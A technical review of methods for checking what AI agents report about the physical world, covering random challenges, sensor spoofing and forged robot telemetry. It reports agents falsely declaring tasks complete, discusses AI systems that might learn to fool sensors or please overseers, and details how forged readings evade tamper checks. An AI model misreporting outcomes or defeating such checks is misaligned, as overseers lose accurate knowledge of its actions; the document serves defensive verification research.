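# Unpredictable physical challenges for verifying what AI agents report about the world

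## Why an agent's report needs an outside check, and what a challenge adds

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads back the results. Some now operate robots and laboratory instruments, and the person who gave the instruction may learn the outcome only from the agent's report. Checking that report requires evidence independent of the agent's account. One family of methods obtains it by issuing an unpredictable physical challenge, such as a random command to a machine, a random flicker of a lamp or an unannounced visit. The checker then judges whether anything other than the reported situation could have produced the response. Most of these methods come from control engineering, biometrics, hardware security and arms control, and were designed for problems other than checking AI agents.

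Suppose an agent in charge of a pumping station reports that the inlet valve is closed. The valve has a stem that moves a steel gate inside the pipe, and a switch trips when the stem reaches the end of its travel. A controller records the switch's state, and a program copies it into a database with a name and a time. The agent bases its report on the database entry and perhaps a camera image. Every step can fail, even if nobody intends to deceive. The switch senses the stem rather than the gate, so if the gate has broken off, the switch stays in the "closed" position while water flows through the pipe. The database entry may be an hour old or belong to a neighboring valve.

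Grid Robotics (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, describes much the same chain for robots, in which a control layer runs the motors, a layer of skills such as grasping sits above it, and a language model at the top issues commands and reads the results. In one example, the grasping skill returns "success" while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The framework therefore separates four questions about any outcome. For the valve, these would be whether the controller accepted the command, whether the motor finished its run, whether the gate is shut, and whether the operator got the intended result, presumably a dry pipe. The framework also distinguishes past events from current states, since a valve that closed at nine may be open again at ten.

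The Verifier is the party that wants to know whether a claim about the physical world is true. The Prover is the party that makes the claim and answers the Verifier's questions. It may be the agent, a device, or the company that runs the pumping station.

### Three ways for the report to be false

The agent may misjudge good evidence. The image shows an open valve and the agent writes "closed".

An honest agent can still make a false report if the evidence it receives is false. For example, a switch may be stuck, a camera feed may be frozen on yesterday's picture, or an intruder may have altered a reading on its way to the database.

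Whoever controls the site or the agent may also want to deceive the Verifier. A site operator can feed the agent false evidence or rewrite its report afterwards. The agent itself might have learned to write reports that please its overseers, regardless of the valve's actual state.

An unpredictable challenge helps most directly against false evidence, because yesterday's picture cannot contain a reaction to a request that the Verifier made ten seconds ago. It helps against a Prover who wants to deceive only to the extent that the Prover cannot answer correctly when the claim is false, and much of the literature is about how far this is true. A challenge does little by itself against misjudgment, because an agent that misread one image can misread the next. The new evidence is useful only if somebody else reads it.

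### Agents that misread what they have in front of them

Misjudgment is the easiest of the three to measure, because in a simulator an experimenter can compare the report with the true state of the scene. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks for robot arms, including setting a table and standing up a chain of dominoes. The agent had to decide when it had finished and declare so, because reaching the goal did not end an episode. A separate scorer determined the outcome from the logged positions of the objects, and the agent did not see the result.

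Claude Code and Codex each declared completion in more than 90% of episodes. These declarations were false 26.0% of the time for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex. Most failed episodes ended in a claim of completion, 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex.

The agents often had the evidence to correct their false claims. For 23 tasks whose outcome is visible in a final picture, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the instruction, a hint, and the last camera images the agent received before declaring the task done. This judge caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true completions. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex 92.1%, although the software sent them new images after every reply that moved an arm. In one episode, Codex wrote that it had placed four upright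 dominoes in a chain, noted that one had fallen during handling, and declared the task done. The same model, given the pictures but not the history, reported that the chain was broken.

The 23 tasks are a favourable selection, because Bai and colleagues left out six whose result is hard to see in a still image, such as a tune played on a xylophone, and one that neither agent solved. The percentages also come from simulation, though the team describes a similar case on a real arm, where Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps and wrongly declared success. Automatic checks on single grasps and placements lowered the share of failures that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%, a change of about one episode with 60 episodes in each condition.

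*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to the valve example. In 125 of its 1,000 simulated household episodes, the agent only has to look at an object and report whether it is open or closed, or on or off. A program then compares the answer with the simulator's hidden state. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.4% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. These models are older than the ones in RUIBench, so the success rates are probably out of date.

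The pattern of the errors may last longer than the error rates. Across ten models, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal, meaning it had neither moved nearer to the object nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and say that their test cannot separate them. The model may have misjudged the scene, or it may report success as a default way to end the episode, whatever the scene looks like. Better images would not help in the second case.

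In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents in digital and physical settings, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an outcome verifiable only if someone can check it with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. They conclude that the public record documents agents' growing reach much better than it documents such checks. The fresh judge in RUIBench roughly meets their standard, since it judges from pictures and ignores what the agent wrote. It is also inexpensive to run, but it doesn't check that the pictures are genuine. That is reasonable in a simulator, but less so at a pumping station someone else owns.

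### Sensor tampering in alignment research

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has its own literature on cameras that no longer show the scene. Much of it starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center. An AI system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan whose video they liked. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan may keep the diamond safe, while another may let a thief replace it with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the two videos look alike. Yet the model could hardly have predicted the second video correctly without some internal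 representation of the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* asks how to train the model to report the tampering when somebody asks whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues think that using many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, is a good idea, but they decline to rely on it. A sufficiently capable system might defeat all the sensors together, and whether it can is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance. They also dislike having people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. Both objections apply to challenges too, since a challenge is one more measurement that a capable system might learn to satisfy.

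*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes training a "reporter" that answers questions from the model's internal state. Developers can train it only on cases that people understand, and in those cases two very different reporters give the same answers. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the room. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only in the case that matters, when the tampering is too good for people to notice.

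*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into an experiment on text. In the dataset closest to the original story, each example is a short program in which a vault starts with a diamond and a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. A program can remove the diamond and still make all three measurements indicate that it is there, for instance by leaving a rock of the same hardness and overwriting the other two readings. A detector can be trained on simple examples free of tampering and on harder ones without labels, and must then tell real diamonds from faked readings.

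The team scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best achievable score. On one set of stories, about an AI that must meet a profit target and satisfy an auditor, some detectors trained on the clean examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate tampered cases as more genuine than clean ones.

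A more recent paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), describes a limit on what training can guarantee. Its example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from one station's readings. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the agent's answers are checked against another station, a capable agent will stop repeating the gauge and infer the wind from its other information. If the checker has only the same jammed gauge, the agent gets full marks for answering "no wind".

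They prove from a formal model of such cases that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, though one may still result. This holds even if all the feedback during training is correct, as long as the evaluator would go wrong somewhere outside training. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and it does not cover strategies that select agents by their internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a method with the same motivation, which labels training examples by the quality of their evaluator. The method cut a model's agreement with wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6%, though three of nine training runs showed no such gain. The tests involved arithmetic and news writing, with no sensors.

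### What makes a challenge sound

All of that work tries to get the truth out of the agent. A challenge goes to the valve.

A challenge is an unpredictable request or stimulus, and the response is the measurement or action that comes back. For instance, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, put radiation detectors through a random sequence of settings and look for changes in the resulting spectra that could indicate tampering. The Verifier hopes to establish freshness, meaning that the response was produced after the Verifier issued the challenge. In computer security the usual tool is a nonce, a random number that the Verifier puts into a request and never uses again, so that an old reply will not match. A nonce makes the message fresh, but the reading inside it can still be old unless the nonce affected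 what the sensor measured.

An attacker at the pumping station has several ways to cheat:

- **Replay** is presenting a genuine recording from an earlier time as if it were current, such as last week's video of the closed valve.
- **Relay** is passing the challenge to a genuine device or scene elsewhere and returning its answer, such as live video of a closed valve at another station.
- **Spoofing** is making a sensor register something that is not there by acting on the signal it measures. A magnet held against a magnetic position switch would do it.
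- **Injection** is inserting false data after the sensor, for example through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real one.

One of the three conditions for a sound challenge is that the Prover must be unable to predict it. Otherwise, the Prover could prepare the right recording in advance and replay it.

The response must also depend on the fact in the claim. If the Verifier makes a lamp in the pump room flicker and the flicker appears in the video, the camera is probably live, but the video may show the wrong valve. The Verifier could instead vary the pressure upstream at random and watch a gauge downstream. If the valve is closed, the gauge should stay still whatever pressure the Verifier chooses, but a broken gauge or an old recording of a still gauge would look the same.

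Finally, the challenge works only if no other source can supply the answer before the deadline. Such a source could be a second valve, a simulator, or a worker who hears about the test, closes the valve, and reopens it once the Verifier is satisfied. In the worker's case, the response is fresh and true even though the original report was false.

Published tests report two error rates for a check. The false acceptance rate is the share of attacks that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine cases that fail. A false acceptance rate means little without a description of the attacks tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the checking method and adjusts to it, will usually succeed more often than the designer's test attacks did.

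### What the odds of guessing leave out

Descriptions of random challenges often quote a very small probability of passing by guesswork. Suppose the camera beside the valve can point in eight directions. In each of five rounds, the Verifier draws one direction uniformly and independently at random, and accepts only if all five pictures show the right view. A Prover who has to choose each picture before learning the request has a 1 in 8 chance of being right in one round and a (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768, chance of being right in all five. With N equally likely requests and k rounds, the chance is 1/Nᵏ.

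The figure depends on the procedure. If the Verifier's software picks one direction half the time, a guesser who always bets on that direction passes with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the choice is unbiased but the Prover may try again after a failure, a thousand attempts bring the chance of at least one pass to about 3%. More rounds also make a genuine camera more likely to fail. One that fails 1% of single requests will fail a five-round test about 4.9% of the time.

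The larger gap is that the calculation applies only to a Prover who answers without seeing the request, and hardly any real Prover has to do that. An honest Prover must receive the request to carry it out, so a dishonest one receives it too. Once the dishonest Prover knows the request is for direction six, it has nothing left to guess. It can pick the sixth of eight stored recordings, turn a camera located at another site, or have a generator, meaning a model or simulator that produces false sensor data, draw the view on demand.

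Let q be the chance that one such answer is convincing and arrives in time. If the rounds are independent, the attacker passes all five with probability q⁵, which is 59% for q = 0.9 and 95% for q = 0.99. Raising the number of directions from 8 to 64 cuts the blind guesser's chance to about one in a billion and forces an attacker with recordings to store more of them. But an attacker whose generator draws any view equally well passes as often as before, because q⁵ does not depend on the number of directions. That attacker is limited by the speed and quality of the forgery, which the 1 in 32,768 figure does not measure.

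## Where false readings enter between the scene and the report

Between the valve and the agent's report lie a physical signal, a sensor, a cable, several programs and a network, and an attacker can put false data into any of them. Where the false data enters determines how good the forgery has to be and how fast the attacker has to produce it. A safeguard such as encryption or a digital signature protects data only from the point where it is applied, so a reading that is already false by then is preserved along with the rest.

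### A sensor as a series of functions

Most published attacks on sensors concern cars, drones, phones and medical devices, with no AI agent involved. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2020 survey of such attacks, fitted them into one model. A sensor starts with a transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, such as the membrane of a microphone. Amplifiers and filters then strengthen and clean the signal, and a converter turns it into numbers. Each component has a transfer function, a rule that gives its output for any input. If the signal xᵢ enters component i together with some noise nᵢ, the next component receives

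xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ).

Chaining all m components gives the measurement

y = fₘ(… f₂(f₁(x₁, n₁), n₂) …, nₘ),

or y = f(x₁, **n**) for short, where x₁ is the physical signal reaching the sensor and **n** lists the noise at every stage. An attacker adds something to the noise, so that

y = f(x₁, **n** + **a′**).

Here **a′** lists what the attacker's signal contributes at each component. The signal may enter where the designer never expected one. For example, the wire between a microphone and its amplifier can act as an antenna for radio waves, so that a voice appears in the recording of a quiet room. Every component processes whatever it receives, and y doesn't show which term produced it.

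An attack in this model is a short sequence of steps. A signal first has to enter the circuit, and then imperfections in the circuit may have to reshape it. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input x by a constant, but a real one outputs something closer to c₀ + c₁x + c₂x². When the input is two tones, the squared term produces new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies, so two inaudible ultrasonic tones can leave an audible one in the recording. Another step relies on aliasing, in which a converter that samples too slowly records a fast vibration as a slow one.

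Because the steps are mathematical, the same sequence can work on different sensors. Yan and colleagues tested this by showing that the steps of a 2013 attack on microphones and a 2015 attack on gyroscopes are enough to compose two later attacks, one on accelerometers and one on microphones. They already knew of the later attacks, which made this easier than predicting new ones. The model also helps designers, since removing any one necessary step stops the attack.

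Part of the classification looks like this, with the components that the attacks clearly exploit:

| Sensor | What disturbs it | Components exploited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) | Light | Transducer | Blinding, false points |
| Ultrasonic distance sensor | Sound | Transducer | Jamming, false distances |
| Camera | Light | Transducer | Blinding |
| Gyroscope | Sound | Transducer, filter, converter | Jamming, false rotation |
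| Accelerometer | Sound | Transducer, amplifier, filter, converter | Jamming, false movement |
| Microphone | Radio waves, sound | Transducer, wire, amplifier, filter, converter | Jamming, false sound |
| Pacemaker lead | Radio waves | Wire | False heart signal |

In one of the accelerometer attacks, sound made a motionless phone register movement, and the false readings steered a model car controlled by the phone's tilt. The camera row lists only blinding, the mildest attack in the table. Someone who wants a convincing picture of a closed valve will usually find it easier to hold a picture in front of the lens, or to replace the image after the camera has taken it, than to interfere with the sensor.

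Yan and colleagues' model leaves out digital links and changes to the thing the sensor measures. Their example of such a change is a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer. The reading is far from the temperature of the room, but it is correct for the air around the probe. Neither better circuitry nor a signature would help, because the sensor is working properly.

### False signals in the air

A satellite navigation receiver is a passive sensor that calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Most civil signals carry nothing that proves who sent them, so a receiver can follow counterfeit signals and report the wrong place or time. If a program later stamps those coordinates on a delivery photograph, or signs them, it certifies the wrong place. The classification by Yan and colleagues has no entry for positioning, but the false signal would enter at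 the first component, as false signals do with lidar.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo that arrives after time τ corresponds to a distance in air of d = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, so a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by about 15 centimeters. According to *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the lidar accepts the first pulse to arrive without verifying that its own laser sent it, so a well-timed pulse from another source creates a point where there is no object. Earlier researchers had made a commercial driving system, Baidu Apollo 2.5, detect objects that did not exist, and others needed no more than 100 false points to fool an object detector. Attacks can also remove real objects from the lidar's map.

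Several defenses examine the map after it is made. A real car hides what is behind it, so the map should show an empty region there, and few laser points should seem to pass through the car. The car should also move plausibly from one frame to the next. All these checks rely on the points the sensor reports, and Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker evades them by keeping the false points in the right relation to one another.

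Hu and colleagues' method tests each pulse separately. Movement shifts the frequency of light, and the shift differs between an echo of the lidar's own pulse and a pulse sent directly by an attacker. They built a testbed to confirm that a lidar can measure the shift, but their results for different roads and driving conditions come from numerical calculations. They prefer their method to PyCRA, which switches the sensor's signal off at random moments, because a car still needs its lidar during the pauses.

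### Faults in the sensor's own circuit

An ultrasonic distance sensor works the same way with sound. If the echo takes time t to return, the distance is d = vt/2, where v is the speed of sound, 343 meters per second. A wall 1.7 meters away returns its echo after about 9.9 milliseconds. If the sensor registers an echo after 3.2 milliseconds instead, it reports an object at 55 centimeters.

Older spoofing attacks had to send a false echo at exactly the right moment. Gluck, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *Spoofing Attack on Ultrasonic Distance Sensors Using a Continuous Signal*, produced false distances with a steady tone that required no timing. When they measured the signals inside a sensor, they found no anomaly in the microphone's output, but the first amplifier put out a short spike, which the sensor counted as an echo. In the notation above, the fault is in f₂, not f₁, so a check on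 the transducer alone would have missed it.

The attack worked on 10 of 11 sensor models, although some allowed only a narrow range of false distances or reacted inconsistently. It also worked on a popular commercial drone, which uses such a sensor to measure its height above the ground. A hovering drone climbed when the ground seemed to come closer, and a descending one stopped in mid-air. The attacker had to be within the sensor's field of reception and had to know how far away the sensor was to choose a particular false distance. The attack could only make objects appear nearer than they were.

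Gluck and colleagues doubt that randomly changing a sensor's frequency could protect it, because the attack does not require one exact frequency. Unpredictability helps only if the attacker needs to know what the defender randomizes.

### The link to the processor

Defenses in the analog circuit can't protect a reading after the converter has turned it into a number. The number travels over a cable or a shared bus to a computer, and an attacker with access to that link can replace it, replay older numbers, or swap the sensor for a manipulated one. Hu and colleagues list attacks on this link separately from attacks that use the sensor's normal signal or some other physical effect. A virtual camera can similarly supply false video, such as a face swapped onto another person's head.

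Gluck and colleagues mention a fingerprinting method as one countermeasure to swapped sensors and replayed data. Ahmed and colleagues demonstrated the method on ultrasonic sensors in a water-treatment testbed. Its protection depends on how well an attacker can imitate the fingerprint, and a recent experiment with a robot arm suggests that attackers may be able to do this well.

### Programs that run before the signature

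ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, is a software toolkit that programs on many robots use to exchange commands, joint positions and camera images. Its secure version authenticates and encrypts these messages. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) changed the messages inside the robot's computer before this protection applied, so the secure version delivered the false messages as authentic.

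The attacker in this experiment needs to run a program beside the robot's software with ordinary user rights, but doesn't need stolen keys or access to the arm. The program could arrive inside a ready-made third-party software package. Shen and colleagues counted 74.7 million downloads of one common type of ROS package, including 7.6 million from outside the major verified publishers. They stress that this does not make those packages malicious.

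In all 200 runs, 100 with the secure version and 100 without it, the arm carried out unauthorized actions while the operator's display showed the normal task. Joint readings arrive every 33 milliseconds, and the false ones were delayed by less than 3 milliseconds, so the delay did little to reveal the attack.

Shen and colleagues then built four automatic checks of the joint data and ran the attack 100 times against each:

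- The first learned the normal limits of position, speed and effort, and the false data passed it in 98% of runs.
- The second compared the reported speed with the change in position. The false data always passed.
- A third looked at whether the small tremors of different joints were related as they are in a real arm, and let through 95%.
- The strongest check used a model trained on genuine recordings to test how predictably each reading followed from earlier ones. It still let through 87%.

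Even if no run failed more than one check, about 80% of the forged runs would pass all four. The checks do catch cruder forgeries. Unrefined simulator output passed the last three checks only 11%, 5% and 13% of the time. The checks stopped catching most forgeries once the team made the false channels consistent with each other and with a real arm's behavior. The figures don't show how often each check rejects a genuine run, which a Verifier would want to know.

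The team also forged images of the finished task. In their examples, views from one camera beside the arm and another on its wrist both appear to show the object in its target place. Shen and colleagues give no success rate for these images, but an automated judge like the one in RUIBench could describe a forged image perfectly and still confirm a task that never happened.

Shen and colleagues deliberately considered only the final picture. They think checking every live camera feed in a place such as a warehouse would be too expensive for a Verifier, and forging several matching feeds in real time would be just as impractical for an attacker. They tested neither claim. The second depends on the speed of video generators, so it may not hold for long.

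As a countermeasure, they proposed but did not build a trusted component at the sensor that signs each measurement, together with a running number, when it is captured. This would stop a program on the robot's computer from inventing or replaying readings, but the component would also sign false echoes.

### The network and the finished photograph

After a trusted component has signed a reading, an attacker on the network can delay or block it but cannot alter it unnoticed. The attacker can also replay an old reading if the message contains no nonce or sequence number. When signed messages include one of these, the network is probably the best-protected part of the chain. Many everyday reports are just uploaded photographs with no such protection.

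*A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas. A DoorDash driver accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer, Byrne Hobart, published the picture next to a photograph of his actual door. DoorDash refunded Hobart and banned the driver.

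Accounts differ on how good the forgery was. According to Small, it looked nothing like the real door. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* describes a rough match in the leaded glass, the tiles and the doormat, but cites the flat lighting and airbrushed look as signs that the picture was fake. Hobart did not need either kind of clue, because he could look at his own doorstep.

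Disputes over pictures of damage are harder to settle, since the person accused may no longer have access to the place. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that an apartment host falsely accused a guest of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage, using images the guest says were digitally manipulated. Airbnb apologized and refunded her almost £4,300.

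Without a second view of the scene, a Verifier can only search the picture for traces of editing, and software does this poorly on security-camera images. In *SurFITR*, Wang, Pang and Leckie (2026) used image generators to make more than 137,000 altered pictures from six surveillance collections. Each edit removed, replaced or added a person or an object. One edit removed the cashier from a register.

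Ten existing detectors, five of them general models that read images and text, had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66, so the worst did no better than chance. Four detectors that the team retrained on the new pictures averaged 0.80 to 0.99, but only 0.66 to 0.83 when the retraining pictures came from just one of the six collections. Changing the image generator made less difference than changing the scenes, which suggests that a detector trained at one site may do badly at another. Wang and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by discarding edits that other models rated as easy to notice.

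### Checking sensors against each other

Redundancy is the obvious alternative to a challenge. Gluck and colleagues suggest comparing a drone's distance sensor with its accelerometer. If the distance sensor shows the ground approaching while the accelerometer registers no movement, at least one of them is wrong. Yan and colleagues found that such comparisons are a commonly suggested defense. They can combine different sensors, different wavelengths, or several measurements over time.

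Comparing readings also reveals accidental faults. At the pumping station, a flow meter that registers running water contradicts a switch stuck in the "closed" position. Comparison requires extra hardware and causes more false alarms, since genuine sensors sometimes disagree.

How much security the comparison adds depends on whether the sensors can fail separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying any one sensor at the station, and success with one does not help with the next. The chance of falsifying all three is then 0.1³, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that the attacker controls the program that collects all three readings, the total rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, and a fourth sensor hardly lowers it.

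The robot arm is a case of such shared control, in which position and speed agreed perfectly because the same attacker supplied both. Someone can also make sensors agree without controlling a common program. A single signal in the air may reach several sensors of the same kind, as Gluck and colleagues note about the tone they used. Someone may also change the scene itself, like the person with the hairdryer, and then every thermometer in the warm air will agree because each is measuring it correctly.

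A challenge catches different attacks than comparing readings does. If an intruder replays last week's readings from the whole station, a comparison won't detect the replay, because those readings agreed with each other. But if the Verifier varies the upstream pressure at random, the replayed readings from the upstream gauge won't match the changes. A challenge to the camera can't detect a stuck switch outside the picture, though a flow meter might.

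Both methods are weak against an attacker who controls the commands as well as the readings. In the robot experiment, the false readings followed the movements the arm was supposed to make. A random movement command would probably have produced false readings that matched it too, although Shen and colleagues did not test one. An attacker who can only aim light or sound at a sensor from outside has a harder task, because an active sensor can change its signal at a moment the attacker cannot predict.

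## Randomly interrupting a sensor's own signal

The simplest such change is to stop transmitting for a moment. Echoes from a wall or a water surface stop when the sensor stops transmitting, so any energy that still reaches the receiver must come from something else. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues developed this idea into PyCRA, which they had first described a year earlier.

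They were thinking mainly of cars and industrial machines. In one of their simulations, a false wheel-speed signal disrupts the antilock brakes of a car on ice, and the car skids off the road. Neither they nor later researchers were trying to check AI agents, but an agent that reports the water level in a tank may depend on the same kind of echo.

### How the silent test works

An active sensor normally sends out a signal A(t). PyCRA multiplies it by a random on-off term u(t), so the sensor actually transmits

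B(t) = u(t)A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1.

The sensor picks the silent moments and keeps them private. Unlike most authentication schemes, PyCRA doesn't need a secret that both sides know, such as a password, because the target only reflects the signal and computes nothing.

In its basic form, the detector turns off the sensor's signal at a random time by setting u to 0, and declares an attack if the receiver's output y(t) is above zero. This exposes an attacker who transmits without monitoring the sensor's signal. A more careful attacker stops transmitting when the sensor does, but a coil or loudspeaker takes time to fall silent. Because the timing is random, the attacker can't stop early to make up for the delay.

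The sensor's own hardware is also slow, which can cause false alarms. In a worked example by Shoukry and colleagues, the sensor switches off its transmitter at 5 milliseconds. The attacker notices at once and switches off too, and the false signal is gone 2 milliseconds later. The sensor's own signal doesn't reach zero until 35 milliseconds, and the basic detector would raise an alarm throughout that decay even if nobody were attacking.

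PyCRA therefore predicts the decay and subtracts it. The prediction comes from a model of the sensor's physics:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

Here x is the sensor's internal state, such as its currents and voltages. The function f describes how the state changes, and h how it produces a reading. The term w covers the model's errors, and v is measurement noise. Running the model without an attacker gives an expected reading ŷ(t), and the residual is the difference between the measurement and this expectation, z(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t). The detector averages the square of the residual over the last T readings of the silent window,

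g(t) = (1/T) Σ z²(τ), summed from τ = t − T + 1 to t,

and raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold set from the noise level. Engineers call this a chi-squared detector, after the distribution that squared Gaussian noise follows. In the example, g rises above the threshold after the transmitter switches off, because the model accounts for the sensor's slow decay but not for the attacker's 2 milliseconds.

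How well g reveals an attack depends on the model's accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the silent window contains 100 readings, the model is typically wrong by 0.005 volts, and an attacker adds 0.2 volts to the first 20 readings. Without the attack, g is about 0.005², or 0.000025. With it, g is about 20 × 0.2²/100, or 0.008, which is more than 300 times higher. But if the model's typical error grew to 0.1 volts, g would be about 0.01 for a genuine sensor even without an attack. A threshold high enough to accept that sensor would also let an attacker make much larger changes undetected. Shoukry and colleagues name temperature and aging as possible causes of such drift.

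### What Shoukry and colleagues take for granted

They assume that the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware, software or wiring. An attacker with such access wouldn't need to forge an echo, and could learn u(t) in advance or replace the readings afterwards. Lidar researchers have mostly made the same assumption. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which is about malware inside lidars, earlier attacks on these sensors all came from outside.

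This assumption seriously limits PyCRA's usefulness to a remote Verifier. PyCRA protects a sensor's owner from outsiders but gives others little protection against the owner. The company that runs the pumping station probably controls the sensor over the tank, and that company may be the Prover.

Shoukry and colleagues also assume that the target can be trusted. If somebody leaves a board under an ultrasonic level sensor, the board reflects each pulse and returns nothing when the pulses stop, so the sensor passes the test and reports the distance to the board. The radar attack mmSpoof uses a more sophisticated reflector. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes the attack as needing no synchronization with the radar and working on commercial car radars from more than 100 meters away. Because the reflector alters and returns the radar's own signal, it should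 have almost nothing to return during a pause, so pausing the signal would probably not expose it.

Finally, they assume that the attacker's equipment cannot stop instantly. If it could, the false signal would stop at the same time as the genuine one and leave no residual. They attribute this delay to physics and assume nothing about the attacker's computing power, since computation can only add to the delay.

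### Coming back at low power

An attacker who has fallen silent must also decide when to resume. Transmitting before the sensor's silence ends reveals the attack, but waiting too long lets the sensor take genuine readings in the meantime. The 2016 version of PyCRA makes this decision harder by adding a "confusion phase". After a silence of random length, the sensor resumes its signal at a reduced amplitude A/β, where β is greater than 1, and returns to full strength only after another random interval. The weak signal is hard to tell from noise, so the attacker has to observe it for longer to be sure it is there.

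Suppose the attacker accepts a probability p of resuming too early in any one challenge. Over K challenges, the chance of being caught is then at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1% and 100 challenges, this comes to 63%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for long needs a much smaller p, and so must wait longer before resuming. Shoukry and colleagues also show that dividing the signal's amplitude by β multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so an attacker takes four times as long to notice a signal at half the amplitude.

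They also prove that as p approaches zero, the chance of noticing the change within any fixed time shrinks roughly in proportion to p. In their example, an attacker who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk has about a one-in-a-billion chance of noticing within a single time step. But this limit assumes a signal of fixed strength, and an attacker with a less extreme p may recognize a strong signal almost immediately. Reducing the signal's amplitude helps prevent this, but makes the sensor's own readings noisier unless the sensor averages them for longer.

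### A wheel sensor and a card reader

The main experiments used a magnetic encoder, a sensor that uses changes in a magnetic field to measure how fast a toothed metal wheel turns. Shoukry and colleagues built one for the toothed ring of a Mazda RX-7 and turned the ring so that the true signal had a frequency of 71 hertz. A second coil, acting as the attacker, produced a false signal that rose from 60 to just over 400 hertz. Whenever the sensor went silent, the attacking coil also stopped, after a delay that the team varied.

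In more than 30 experiments, detection accuracy depended on how long the attacker took to stop and how often the sensor took a reading. At 10,000 readings a second, PyCRA could accurately distinguish attacks from normal operation if the attacker took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 readings a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. The team surveyed commercially available coils and concluded that any coil powerful enough for the attack would take well over 200 microseconds to stop.

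PyCRA could also recover the wheel's true speed. The receiver's signal contains the frequencies of both the wheel and the attacker, but during a silence only the attacker's frequency departs from the predicted decay. The sensor can discard that frequency and keep the other. Recovering the speed requires more evidence than detecting the attack. In more than 90 experiments, the attacker's signal usually had to linger for 10 to 15 milliseconds before PyCRA could identify it accurately. An attacker who stops within 2 milliseconds, as in the worked example, might therefore be detected without the sensor recovering the true speed.

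The other experiment used PyCRA to detect eavesdroppers on radio-frequency identification (RFID) readers, which are used in door locks, for example. A reader sends out a magnetic signal that powers a tag and carries its reply. An eavesdropper's antenna transmits nothing, but it draws energy from the signal and so changes how the signal responds when the reader switches off and on. Shoukry and colleagues set the alarm threshold high enough that a tag alone would not trigger it. They recorded more than an hour of signals with the antenna at different distances, and PyCRA detected every eavesdropper close enough to pick up the exchange.

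### The attacker between two readings

The attacker's delay is physically unavoidable, but a digital sensor may not register it because the sensor records nothing between readings. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that an attacker can exploit these gaps.

The condition is that the attacker's delay must be shorter than the interval between two of the sensor's readings. The attacker must also detect when the sensor's signal begins to fall. The false signal is then gone by the sensor's next reading and leaves no trace in the residual. According to the *Sampling Race* summary from KAIST, the team's university, an attacker who meets the same condition can defeat the confusion phase. Such an attacker can also defeat the chi-squared detector wherever the attack equipment can be made fast enough.

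Shin and colleagues added PyCRA's test to a real medical drop counter, which monitors the drops in an infusion, and bypassed the test completely. The attacker's signal stopped in less than 5 microseconds, the interval between readings at 200,000 readings a second. Shoukry and colleagues had said that high-end microcontrollers could reach that rate, but their own experiments used much lower rates.

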